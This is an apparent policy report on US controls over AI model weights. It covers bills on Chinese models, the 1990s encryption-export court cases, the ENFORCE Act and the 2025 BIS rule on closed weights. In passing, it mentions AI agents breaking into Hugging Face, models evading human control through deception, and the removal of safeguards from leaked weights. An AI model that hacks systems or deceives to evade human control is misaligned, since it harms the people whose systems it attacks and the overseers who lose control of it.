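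The evidence on danger does not clearly support treating Chinese models separately. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. The institute and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found it significantly weaker in cyber capabilities than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Just Security's case against a ban proposes safety tests for all highly capable models, whatever their origin. Tests would address dangerous capabilities better than an import ban, which would leave an equally dangerous American model on the market. They would do less about a well-hidden backdoor or a future cut in supply.

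### Restrictions without a new law

The Trump administration has considered several ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without waiting for Congress. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials discussed adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List in 2025, as well as issuing a security advisory and using supply-chain powers against Chinese open-weight models. They also considered an order allowing American companies to host these models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared regulation would stifle innovation blocked all these plans.

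The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the effort. The Entity List is poorly suited to stopping downloads because it restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they receive from it. Companies might still avoid a listed developer to be safe. An import ban written by Congress, like Hawley's, would at least apply to the downloads that officials want to stop.

Industry opposition was broad. In Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), companies including Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI, Google, DoorDash and SpaceX warned against "premature restrictions on open models". The letter never mentions China, so a signatory could support it and still accept limits aimed only at Chinese developers. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

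By November the administration was considering a milder step that would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. It had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company. Disclosure would let businesses and their customers decide whether to use Chinese models, but customers could not learn from a model's origin alone whether it was unsafe or where their data went.

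### Promoting American models instead

Hawley's bill has not advanced since the day he introduced it, when the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists no amendments, and AIP's *Decoupling America’s Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* shows no cosponsors or later action. As of December 2026, the bill is weeks from expiring with the current Congress.

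The House has shown more interest in promoting American open-weight models. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)*, and a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee approved it five days later. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to find and address barriers to the use of American open models (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). The department would also assess leading models from foreign adversaries for risks to personal data, supply chains and national security, and for censorship and weak safeguards. It would then publish a comparison of the foreign and American models' cost, performance and adoption.

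Evans and Hawley both want Americans to rely less on Chinese AI, but their bills would have opposing effects on American developers. Evans wants more companies to adopt models like Nvidia's Nemotron, while Hawley's export ban would make publishing those models' weights legally dangerous.

Evans's bill would limit government support to models that US persons develop and make available. An American company's retrained version of Qwen might be hard to classify, since Americans would have done only part of the development. The public comparison could also backfire if it showed that a Chinese model was cheaper, nearly as capable and reasonably safe on an American server, because the Commerce Department would then in effect be recommending it.

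The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, in *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), dismissed the bill as a sign of anxiety in Washington. Publicity alone will not produce a competitive American model. In November, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked President Trump for more practical help, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. They wanted American open-weight developers to get access to federal computing resources, and government agencies to use those developers' models.

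## The 1990s encryption dispute and whether code can be controlled like a product

Hawley's bill would make it legally risky for an American company to publish a model's weights. In the 1990s the government put similar limits on encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Americans needed an export licence to post such software online, and two professors challenged the requirement under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Their cases still matter because the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, as Mark and Scher point out in *Governing AI R&D* (2025).

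### Encryption as a munition

At the start of the 1990s, encryption software was on the same export list as weapons, and the State Department decided who could send it abroad. Officials feared that strong encryption would help foreign intelligence targets hide their communications, according to a government declaration in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999).

In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Other people posted it on the internet, and users abroad soon had copies. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether to charge Zimmermann with illegal export, then dropped the case in January 1996.

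MIT Press had meanwhile published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a printed book. The government did not usually treat books as munitions, and trying to stop this one would have started a fight over freedom of the press. Anyone abroad could scan the pages and turn the text back into a working program, as volunteers in Europe did with a later version in 1997.

In December 1996, President Clinton moved export controls on nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Encryption was still harder to export than other software. Posting it online counted as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners out, and the usual exceptions for published software and for products already available abroad did not apply. Printed source code was exempt, but exporting the same code on a floppy disk required a licence.

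Officials then relaxed the limits in stages. They first let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many possibilities as the 40-bit keys common in exported software until then. Officials dropped this condition by the end of 1998. In January 2000 they let companies sell retail products of any strength to most countries after a single review, and exempted publicly available source code from licensing, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*.

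The controls failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners who wanted it. They had more effect on people who used whatever encryption came with their software, because American companies shipped deliberately weakened versions abroad. In 2015, researchers showed that many websites still accepted the old "export-grade" encryption and that attackers could exploit it. The controls may have let American intelligence agencies read messages for some extra years, but there is no public measure of how much they learned.

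### What the courts decided

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a fixed-length output that is hard to reverse. Bernstein thought the distinction was absurd and wrote Snuffle to show how to build an encryption system around a hash function. The code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until someone added the hash function.

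The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish the code, a paper about it and a set of instructions in English. The department dropped the licence requirement for the paper after he sued.

In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to explain their methods to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. It rejected the government's argument that it was regulating only what the code made a computer do, reasoning that expression does not lose its protection just because it is also functional.

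The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, because people needed official permission before speaking. Courts rarely accept such restraints, and this one had no effective limits. Officials could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy, their 90-day deadline no longer applied if they referred the application to the President, and applicants could not appeal to a court.

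Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to communicate, but argued that most people want encryption code for what it does, so exporting it was more like conduct than speech. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to him, but would not have struck them down for everyone.

The majority described its decision as narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it took no position on object code, the form that machines run. It also did not have to decide whether publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security, because the government had not argued that it would. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rules changed before that panel could decide it. *Bernstein* therefore has no force as precedent,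 although lawyers still cite its reasoning.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence for an electronic version if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

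That decision still stands, but it did not give Junger the right to publish. The judges wrote that national security can outweigh free speech, and that courts should consider what code does when deciding whether a restriction is justified. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rules would reduce it. The Sixth Circuit found too little evidence to settle this and sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new rules.

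### Code as expression

The argument that the First Amendment protects the publication of model weights has three premises: code is expression, weights are code, and a licence requirement is a prior restraint. If all three are true, the government would need an exceptionally strong reason to make a developer get permission before posting weights online. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the argument has less bearing on closed weights, the only kind that the January 2025 rule controlled.

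During the dispute over the June 2026 order, the digital rights group EFF, which represented Bernstein, argued that "code is still speech" and that restrictions on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as the old encryption rules. But neither *Bernstein* nor *Junger* held that all code is speech.

The legal scholar Orin Kerr used a padlock to illustrate the problem with protecting everything informative as speech. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech. Almost any object can convey information about itself, so a court that used this test would have to protect nearly everything.

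The Third Circuit adopted much of this reasoning in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). Defense Distributed publishes files for making guns on 3D printers, and New Jersey had made it a crime to give such files to residents who had no manufacturer's licence. The court held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. To decide whether particular code is covered, a court must look at what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, and what, if anything, the code communicates. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain these things.

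In August 2026, Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code" without further signs of expression (Defense Distributed, 2026). In September, the Court told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026). The Court's answer could matter a great deal for model weights.

The government can restrict code for what it does, even when the code is protected as speech. In 2001 the Second Circuit considered a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that programmers could communicate through the code but upheld the restriction on distributing it, because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock discs. In 2008 a federal court in Arizona upheld an indictment for exporting nuclear simulation software, although the defendant argued that code is speech.

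### Weights as code

The second premise is the weakest. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) compares a small model's source code with its weights. Someone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert learns almost nothing from reading the weights, which are a list of numbers. Weights mainly determine how a machine processes an input, so Rozenshtein considers them closer to object code than to a mathematical paper.

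Recent scholarship mostly agrees. Mark and Scher, who favour restrictions on dangerous AI, think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) argue that sharing weights is conduct rather than speech because people do not use them to communicate with each other.

However, the comparison with object code does not settle the matter. Mark and Scher write that the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code, but the judges expressly left that question open. The Second Circuit treated object code as potentially protected when programmers use it to communicate with each other.

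Researchers can also learn from weights without reading them number by number, by running the model, measuring how its parts respond and checking whether a published result holds up. The *Bernstein* court gave some importance to a similar use of source code, which other cryptographers could compile into a working program and test. A university team that publishes weights with a paper so that others can examine its model would therefore have a better claim under the Third Circuit's test than a company that releases a model mainly as a product.

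Rozenshtein considers the related argument that weights are scientific data, like seismograph readings. He replies that people mostly use weights to run a model, whereas they use seismograph readings to learn about earthquakes. That is true of most downloads, but his reply would not apply to a researcher who shares weights only for study.

TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) makes another argument, that the text a chatbot writes is protected speech. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to decide, and that the case then settled. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that AI outputs belong in less protected categories.

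Even if outputs are fully protected, people do not necessarily have a right to the weights. Rozenshtein compares a model to a video game, which the government could not ban just because its object code is not speech, since players have a right to the game itself. But most people use AI models over the internet and never need the weights. The argument for a right to the weights would be stronger for someone who needs to run a model privately, such as a journalist who cannot safely send confidential documents to an AI company.

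### Licences as prior restraint

If a court treated publishing weights as speech, a licence requirement would be a prior restraint, but not every prior restraint is unconstitutional. Courts have accepted some licensing systems that set clear standards, require quick decisions and let applicants go to court. Mark and Scher think Congress could design an approval system for AI models that meets these conditions.

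The existing export rules would be harder to defend. Officials still judge licence applications on broad grounds of national security and foreign policy, and ECRA exempts export control decisions from the main law used to challenge federal agencies in court. Developers can still bring constitutional claims, but one who was refused permission to publish could make many of the same complaints as Bernstein.

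Mark and Scher also expect courts to be more lenient if the government regulates what a model can do rather than the ideas it conveys. That would help the government once a court was weighing its reasons, but it might not save a licensing system with no limits on officials' discretion. All three judges in *Bernstein*, including the dissenter, agreed that the government's purpose was irrelevant to whether the rules were a prior restraint.

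Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to support a restriction based on content. In that case, the Supreme Court let the government stop an organisation from training two terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, even without proof that either group was planning an imminent attack. Mark and Scher argue that releasing a dangerous model could likewise save terrorists time and money. The comparison is imperfect because the case concerned help given directly to named terrorist groups, while a developer who posts weights online offers them to everyone.

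A simple order not to publish would face the hardest legal test, because the government generally has to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Officials would need strong evidence about a particular model to meet that standard, such as tests showing that it could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order.

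### Whether controls on published weights would work

A licence requirement could survive in court and still fail to keep weights out of foreign hands. Copying a file is almost free, and *The Open Weight Paradox*, an online essay, points out that nobody can meaningfully control weights after their release. By the time the State Department ordered Defense Distributed to take down its first gun files in 2013, people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times.

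A release cannot be undone, which can also justify acting earlier. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes how a court in the earlier Defense Distributed litigation considered that nobody could recall the files once they were online. This is a good reason to test a model before its developer releases the weights, but it does not help with models already on the internet.

Foreign alternatives limit what an American rule can achieve. Cryptographers in other countries could write strong encryption without American code, and Chinese developers already publish some of the best open-weight models. A ban on publishing an American model would withhold little if a comparable Chinese model were available. If the American model were well ahead, a ban could delay access to its capabilities. Even a few months might help defenders fix software flaws before attackers had a tool to find them.

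### How weights differ from encryption

Open weights most closely resemble 1990s encryption software. Like PGP, they spread as files anyone can copy, and restrictions mainly affect developers who obey the law. But several differences make closed weights easier to control than encryption was.

Model weights are much harder to recreate than encryption code. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, so the description was almost as useful as the code. Someone who knows how DeepSeek-V3 works would still have to train it to recreate its weights. The original training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which would take a single processor about 260 years at 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A company needs thousands of processors to do this in a reasonable time, so only a limited number of organisations can train the most capable models.

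Printing the weights in a book, as was done with PGP's source code, would not work either. At 1,000 numbers to a page, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters would fill 671 million pages. Running the model also requires expensive hardware, whereas PGP ran on an ordinary home computer. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 671 gigabytes, more than eight processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold. Chip controls can therefore make a large model harder to use even after its weights have spread, although smaller models will run on a laptop.

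Developers' interests also differ. Encryption companies wanted to sell their software abroad and lost customers because of the rules. A developer of a closed model would mostly keep its weights private even without an export ban, though a ban could still stop it from placing a copy in a foreign data centre.

For closed weights, theft is therefore a more serious concern than an open sale. Trevino and Nikolich point to security research that treats weights as valuable assets that people may steal or misuse. Because a hacker or a bribed employee will not apply for an export licence, a licensing rule can help against them only if the government makes protecting the weights a condition of the licence. For example, it could require a developer to limit who can copy the file and to monitor large transfers out of its data centres.

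## The ENFORCE Act and the 2025 rule on closed model weights

The Commerce Department wrote security conditions of this kind into a rule on closed model weights in January 2025. Eight months earlier, four members of the House had introduced the ENFORCE Act because they doubted the department had clear power over AI models. Congress did not pass the act, and the department abandoned its rule two days before companies had to start complying.

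### Why officials wanted to control weights

The argument for controlling weights starts from the fact that large models are expensive to train but easy to copy. The January 2025 rule applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per processor, that much training would occupy 10,000 processors for about nine and a half months. A 671-gigabyte file, the size of DeepSeek-V3's weights, passes through a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about nine minutes, and the recipient gets the trained model without the expense of training it.

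The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains why the rule controls weights rather than other parts of a model. A model's design and supporting code are often public, or competitors can work them out. But a model produces meaningless output without trained weights, and a rival cannot train its own without thousands of advanced chips. The case for controlling weights therefore depends on the chip controls, because a rival with enough chips has much less need for American weights.

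Weights also matter for safety because anyone who holds them can remove the model's refusals without the developer noticing. BIS warned that a terrorist group could permanently gain the model's full abilities by obtaining the weights once.

A model's weights would lose value as better models appeared, however. Leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months in cyber capabilities, so keeping a frontier model's weights secret mainly delays others' access to comparable capabilities. BIS similarly wrote that a staged release would let people study each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread.

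### What the ENFORCE Act would have allowed

Michael McCaul introduced the bill on 8 May 2024 with fellow Republican John Moolenaar and Democrats Raja Krishnamoorthi and Susan Wild. McCaul's committee complained that a leading American company could sell its most powerful AI system to China without applying for a licence, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Bipartisan Bill Could Expand BIS Export Control Authority for AI* (2024). That was broadly true because the Commerce Control List had no entry for model weights, though a sale to a company on the Entity List would probably still have needed a licence.

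The text, U.S. Congress' *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024), would let the government control "covered" AI systems, including their weights. The Commerce Department would have a year to define the term, in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Until then, an interim definition would apply, based on what a model can do rather than how much computing went into it. A model would qualify if it performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security and foreign policy. The bill gives three examples:

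- making it much easier to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across a wide range of targets;
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

Adding safeguards would not exempt a model, because the bill also covers models that someone "could foreseeably" modify to do these things. That makes sense for weights, since anyone with the file can remove the safeguards. The bill would also cover a model with no proven dangerous abilities if it resembled, or performed as well as, one that had developed them unexpectedly. Officials could then act before testing was complete, but developers would struggle to tell whether the law applied to them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would plausibly meet the cyber test, and any model of similar strength might then be covered too.

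The bill would also regulate what Americans do for foreign AI developers. Suppose an American engineer joins a laboratory in Abu Dhabi to help train a powerful model. The engineer may bring no controlled item from the United States, and ECRA's short list of military activities does not cover ordinary AI work. Under the bill, the President could require the engineer to get a licence for any activity that "may support" the design, development, production or use of a covered system.

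The licensing power also covers services related to such systems, which could include running a model for foreign customers through an API. If Congress had passed this text, the Commerce Department would have had a much firmer legal basis for restricting access to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### The exemption for informational materials

The bill's last section addresses the exemption for informational materials, which ECRA adopts from IEEPA, the emergency-powers law. A developer could argue that the exemption covers model weights.

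IEEPA's exemption does not cover exports that the government controls under the Export Administration Act of 1979. ECRA replaced most of that act in 2018, but Congress left the old reference in IEEPA. The ENFORCE Act would replace that reference with one to ECRA, so anything the Commerce Department controlled under ECRA's licensing powers would lose the exemption.

Besides updating a citation, the change would remove the requirement that foreign-policy controls serve nonproliferation or counterterrorism in order to override the exemption. Developers who publish weights would lose a statutory defence, although they could still raise the free-speech objections that Bernstein and Junger raised about encryption software.

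### Support, vote and successors

Supporters stressed that the bill would not restrict anything by itself. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) points out that BIS would gain authority over AI systems without having to use it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that backed the bill, argued that it merely settled that BIS's authority extends to the weights of covered systems. This argument understates the bill, which would also create new powers over Americans' services and weaken the exemption for informational materials.

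The American Action Forum accepted that the bill would probably limit adversaries' access to American AI, but warned against export controls that are too strict and broad. The interim definition gives some reason for that worry because it would leave much to officials' interpretation.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024, according to LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024). It did not become law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

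Supporters of export controls have mostly pursued narrower measures in the present Congress. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, recommended six bills in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. The bills cover advanced chips, chip smuggling, chipmaking equipment (two bills), rented computing and distillation. As Feith describes them, none would give BIS a general power over model weights. The bill on rented computing, the Remote Access Security Act, covers one part of the ENFORCE Act's subject, the use of American technology without a transfer.

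McCaul had argued that BIS "lacks the clear legal authority" to control exports of AI systems, as WTTL's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee* reported. The law firm Snell & Wilmer wrote only that BIS "arguably" lacked that authority. Yet ten days after that Congress ended, BIS began to control closed weights under the existing ECRA. No court ever reviewed the rule, so McCaul may still have been right. But the need for a new law is clearest for published weights and for Americans' services to foreign developers, which the rule did not cover.

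### What the rule controlled

BIS gave the weights a new classification number, 4E091, on the Commerce Control List. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The entry covered the parameters of closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 operations. That is ten times the level at which Part 850 prohibits investment and about 30 times the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3. BIS chose this threshold because companies already stored less powerful models around the world and foreign developers offered models similar to those. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities much easier.

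The rule used the same basic formula as the earlier compute examples but settled some questions that Part 850 leaves open. Developers had to count fine-tuning and any other later training. If more than 10 per cent of the training operations used unpublished data from another model, they also had to count the computing that generated the data. If that model's weights were unpublished too, they had to add the computing used to train it.

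For example, a company might use 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model, a fifth of them on text generated by its own private model. If training the private model took 5 × 10^25 operations, the total would be at least 1.1 × 10^26. The new model's weights would be controlled even though neither training run reached the threshold. Without this provision, a developer could have avoided the rule by using much of the computation to train an earlier model, then training the new one on its output.

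Sending controlled weights to any foreign country required a licence or an exception. BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies trained abroad on advanced chips covered by US rules. A laboratory in Abu Dhabi that trained a closed model on Nvidia chips might therefore have needed American permission to send the weights to Saudi Arabia.

The rule did not restrict API access. It also exempted permanent employees of companies based in the United States or 18 favoured countries and territories from the deemed-export requirement for weights. An American laboratory could therefore let an Indian engineer on its permanent staff work with its weights in California without a licence.

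### Published weights and the floating threshold

The rule exempted any model whose weights the developer had published, however powerful it was. It also treated some closed models more leniently because of the open-weight models already available.

A company could train a published model further and keep the new version private without bringing it under the rule, as long as the extra training stayed below a limit. The limit was the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25 per cent of a figure based on the best open model. (The preamble gives 2 × 10^25, but the control-list entry, which sets the legal requirement, gives 2.5 × 10^25.) A hospital, for instance, could adapt an open model to its records without asking whether the result was export-controlled.

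The figure based on the best open model also determined when the main threshold would rise:

controlled at or above = the larger of 10^26 and N

N is the number of operations needed, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model that matches the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. The following examples show how the exemptions worked, with N at most 10^26 in all but the last.

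| Model | Controlled? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, 8 × 10^25 operations | No | Below 10^26 |
| Closed model, 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Above 10^26 |
| The same model after its developer publishes the weights | No | Published |
| Private version of an open model: 9 × 10^25, plus 2 × 10^25 of extra training | No | Extra training is below the limit |
| Private version of the same open model, plus 3 × 10^25 | Yes | The total exceeds 10^26 and the extra training exceeds the limit |
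| Closed model, 2 × 10^26, when N is 3 × 10^26 | No | The threshold has risen to 3 × 10^26 |

BIS meant the floating threshold to exempt closed models weaker than the best open one, since nobody would have reason to steal them. The wording did not fully achieve this, because N measures training compute rather than ability. If an open developer matched the best closed models with very little compute and published its methods, N would be low and the threshold would stay at 10^26. A less capable closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would then still be controlled.

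This case was likely, because DeepSeek released its low-budget R1 within a week of the rule's publication. An efficient open model like R1 could make it pointless to keep a closed model's weights secret, without raising the threshold.

Developers could classify their own models using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or they could ask BIS to decide. Someone would still have had to choose the benchmarks and estimate how much computing a competitor would need, which is much harder than counting the operations in a company's own training run.

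### Storing weights abroad

American AI companies often want copies of their models in foreign data centres, partly to give customers there faster service. The rule let companies based in the United States or the 18 favoured places do this without a licence almost anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The operative text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, set conditions on the building, computers and staff.

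The data centre had to meet security requirements consistent with FedRAMP High, the federal government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud systems, and an approved outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

The operator had to keep the weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used. It also had to examine every connection through which the weights could leak and limit how much data each could carry. If someone could extract the full file through a connection within six months, the operator could allow access only through a narrow, well-secured API. For a 671-gigabyte file, this would apply to any connection allowed to carry more than about 43 kilobytes a second. An ordinary home internet connection is far faster,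 so most useful connections would have come under this requirement.

The operator could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or military, or for a company on the Entity List. People who had worked for other Chinese companies needed extra vetting. The operator also had to run a programme to detect employees who might steal or misuse the weights.

These conditions were probably the most valuable part of the weight controls. Developers of closed models rarely give customers the weights, so the licence requirement prevented something few of them wanted to do. Many more had a reason to store a copy in a foreign data centre, where poor security could expose it.

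### Why officials left open weights alone

BIS followed a policy that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department, had recommended six months earlier. President Biden had asked the NTIA to study models with widely available weights. In its report of 30 July 2024, the NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting them and recommended that the government monitor the risks, build up its ability to evaluate models and be ready to act if the evidence changed.

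The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups could use the weights to study safety and defences against cyberattacks. Small companies could build products that the largest developers had neglected, and BIS noted that many of the best translation applications came from such companies. BIS also judged that open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, and it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations.

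The exemption let a developer publish a model that it would have needed a licence to send to a single university in Brazil. BIS could defend this by arguing that developers will not publish weights casually, because doing so means losing their exclusive product. That incentive makes publication rarer but does not reduce the danger of a model once it is published.

Officials have since become more favourable to open weights. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to develop them, and the House subcommittee that approved Gabe Evans's bill in 2026 wanted more businesses to use them. The Trump administration's main concern about Chinese open-weight models has been that Americans use them. The ENFORCE Act's definition of a covered system, however, does not distinguish between open and closed weights.

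### Objections to the rule

The most basic technical objection is that training compute is a poor measure of danger. BIS replied that performance generally rises with compute "given a fixed model architecture", and that developers set their compute budgets before training begins, so they could tell in advance whether they would need a licence. BIS promised to consider better measures as they became available.

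That is a good defence of compute as a simple first test, but architectures change, as DeepSeek-V3's efficient design showed. A small model trained on biological data could also be more dangerous in one respect than a much larger general assistant. Unlike Part 850, the rule had no lower threshold for biological models. The ENFORCE Act's capability test addresses the danger more directly, but nobody can apply it with confidence until the model exists. A better rule would use compute to decide which models the government should test, and the test results to decide which weights to control.

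Others object that controls on American weights achieve little if foreign developers publish similarly capable models. BIS accepted this reasoning when it created the floating threshold. A lead of a few months could still justify controlling a model that finds software flaws, but not controlling abilities that open models already have.

Foreign governments and American companies disliked how the rule divided the world into tiers. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the favoured list, which left out Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies. The Commerce Department complained when it abandoned the rule that it would have reduced dozens of countries to second-tier status. Nvidia also opposed the rule, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

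This objection is much stronger for chips, which the rule rationed in most countries, than for weights. A Polish bank could have kept using an American model through an API, and the developer could have run that model in a secure data centre in Warsaw. The bank would have had trouble only if it wanted its own copy of a closed frontier model, which few developers would have sold it anyway. Still, a presumption of refusal for all Polish companies was hard to justify on security grounds when the rule could have applied the same storage conditions to them.

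The rule also did little about theft inside the United States. A company that kept its weights in Virginia exported nothing, so it generally did not have to meet the storage conditions, even though a hacker could copy the file just as quickly from there as from abroad. Export law is a poor tool for regulating domestic security, but most American developers keep their most valuable weights in the country, so the rule left much of the risk to voluntary security measures.

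The rule also did not prevent distillation, because it deliberately left API access open. Feith told the Senate that Chinese laboratories were using the technique at scale. A developer could comply with every requirement on weights and still lose some of its investment this way.

### Announced, unenforced and still on the books

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. BIS therefore never enforced the licence requirement for weights, and there is no evidence of how it would have worked in practice.

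The announcement focused on chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* that BIS had not specifically addressed the controls on weights. The government's regulatory agenda described a plan to rescind "portions" of the framework and issue a simpler replacement, which added to the uncertainty.

BIS has to publish another rule to repeal a regulation; an announcement is not enough. It sent a final rule to the White House budget office for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The weight controls were still in the regulations in August.

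Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the May 2025 announcement. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO agreed with the Commerce Department that the rescission planned in the announcement was only a first step. But GAO found that the announcement's instruction not to enforce the rule was final and applied to everyone, so it was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. GAO concluded that the original rule remained legally in force.

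GAO cannot make the department enforce the rule, but its decision leaves exporters with some legal risk. The law firm Pillsbury advises them to keep checking transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case. A company that sent controlled weights abroad in June 2025 could in theory face penalties until June 2030 if a later administration decided to enforce the rule. The company could argue that it relied on the department's public promise, which would make a prosecution difficult, but the promise did not change the text of the regulation.

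The delay also caused problems with chips. Feith explained that the Biden administration had moved some older restrictions on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries into the 2025 rule. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule without replacing it, subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia could apparently buy Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. BIS said on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence.

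## The Remote Access Security Act and the control of rented computing

A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needs an American licence to buy Blackwell chips, but both the subsidiary and its parent company in Shanghai can rent them from a Malaysian data centre without one. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department require a licence for such rentals. The final text of the annual defence bill would order the department to do so for AI chips.

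### What BIS told the cloud companies

The gap rests on the advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are letters, not regulations, that BIS wrote to answer companies' questions about their own business.

The oldest is a January 2009 letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) to a company whose customers stored data or ran programs on its machines. BIS answered that selling this "computational capacity" is not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. If the provider also sends the customer controlled software, or unpublished manuals explaining how to use the system, the EAR still apply to those items.

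Under the same letter, a provider is not the exporter of results that a customer sends abroad, and it does not have to ask about customers' nationality. However, Americans need a licence for any service that they know will directly help with chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or with missiles in certain countries. Knowing includes being aware that something is highly probable. In May 2025 BIS warned that training a model for a Chinese customer can also require a licence if the provider knows that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

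The 2009 letter also covered computers that BIS had let companies export without a licence on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, even over a network. BIS kept that condition for machines that a provider could identify individually, but dropped it for clouds that spread work over many machines, because nobody could tell which ones a customer was using. BIS could therefore already limit remote use through conditions on hardware exports. Its reason for exempting clouds is weak for AI training, since a customer training a large model usually has particular racks of processors to itself for weeks.

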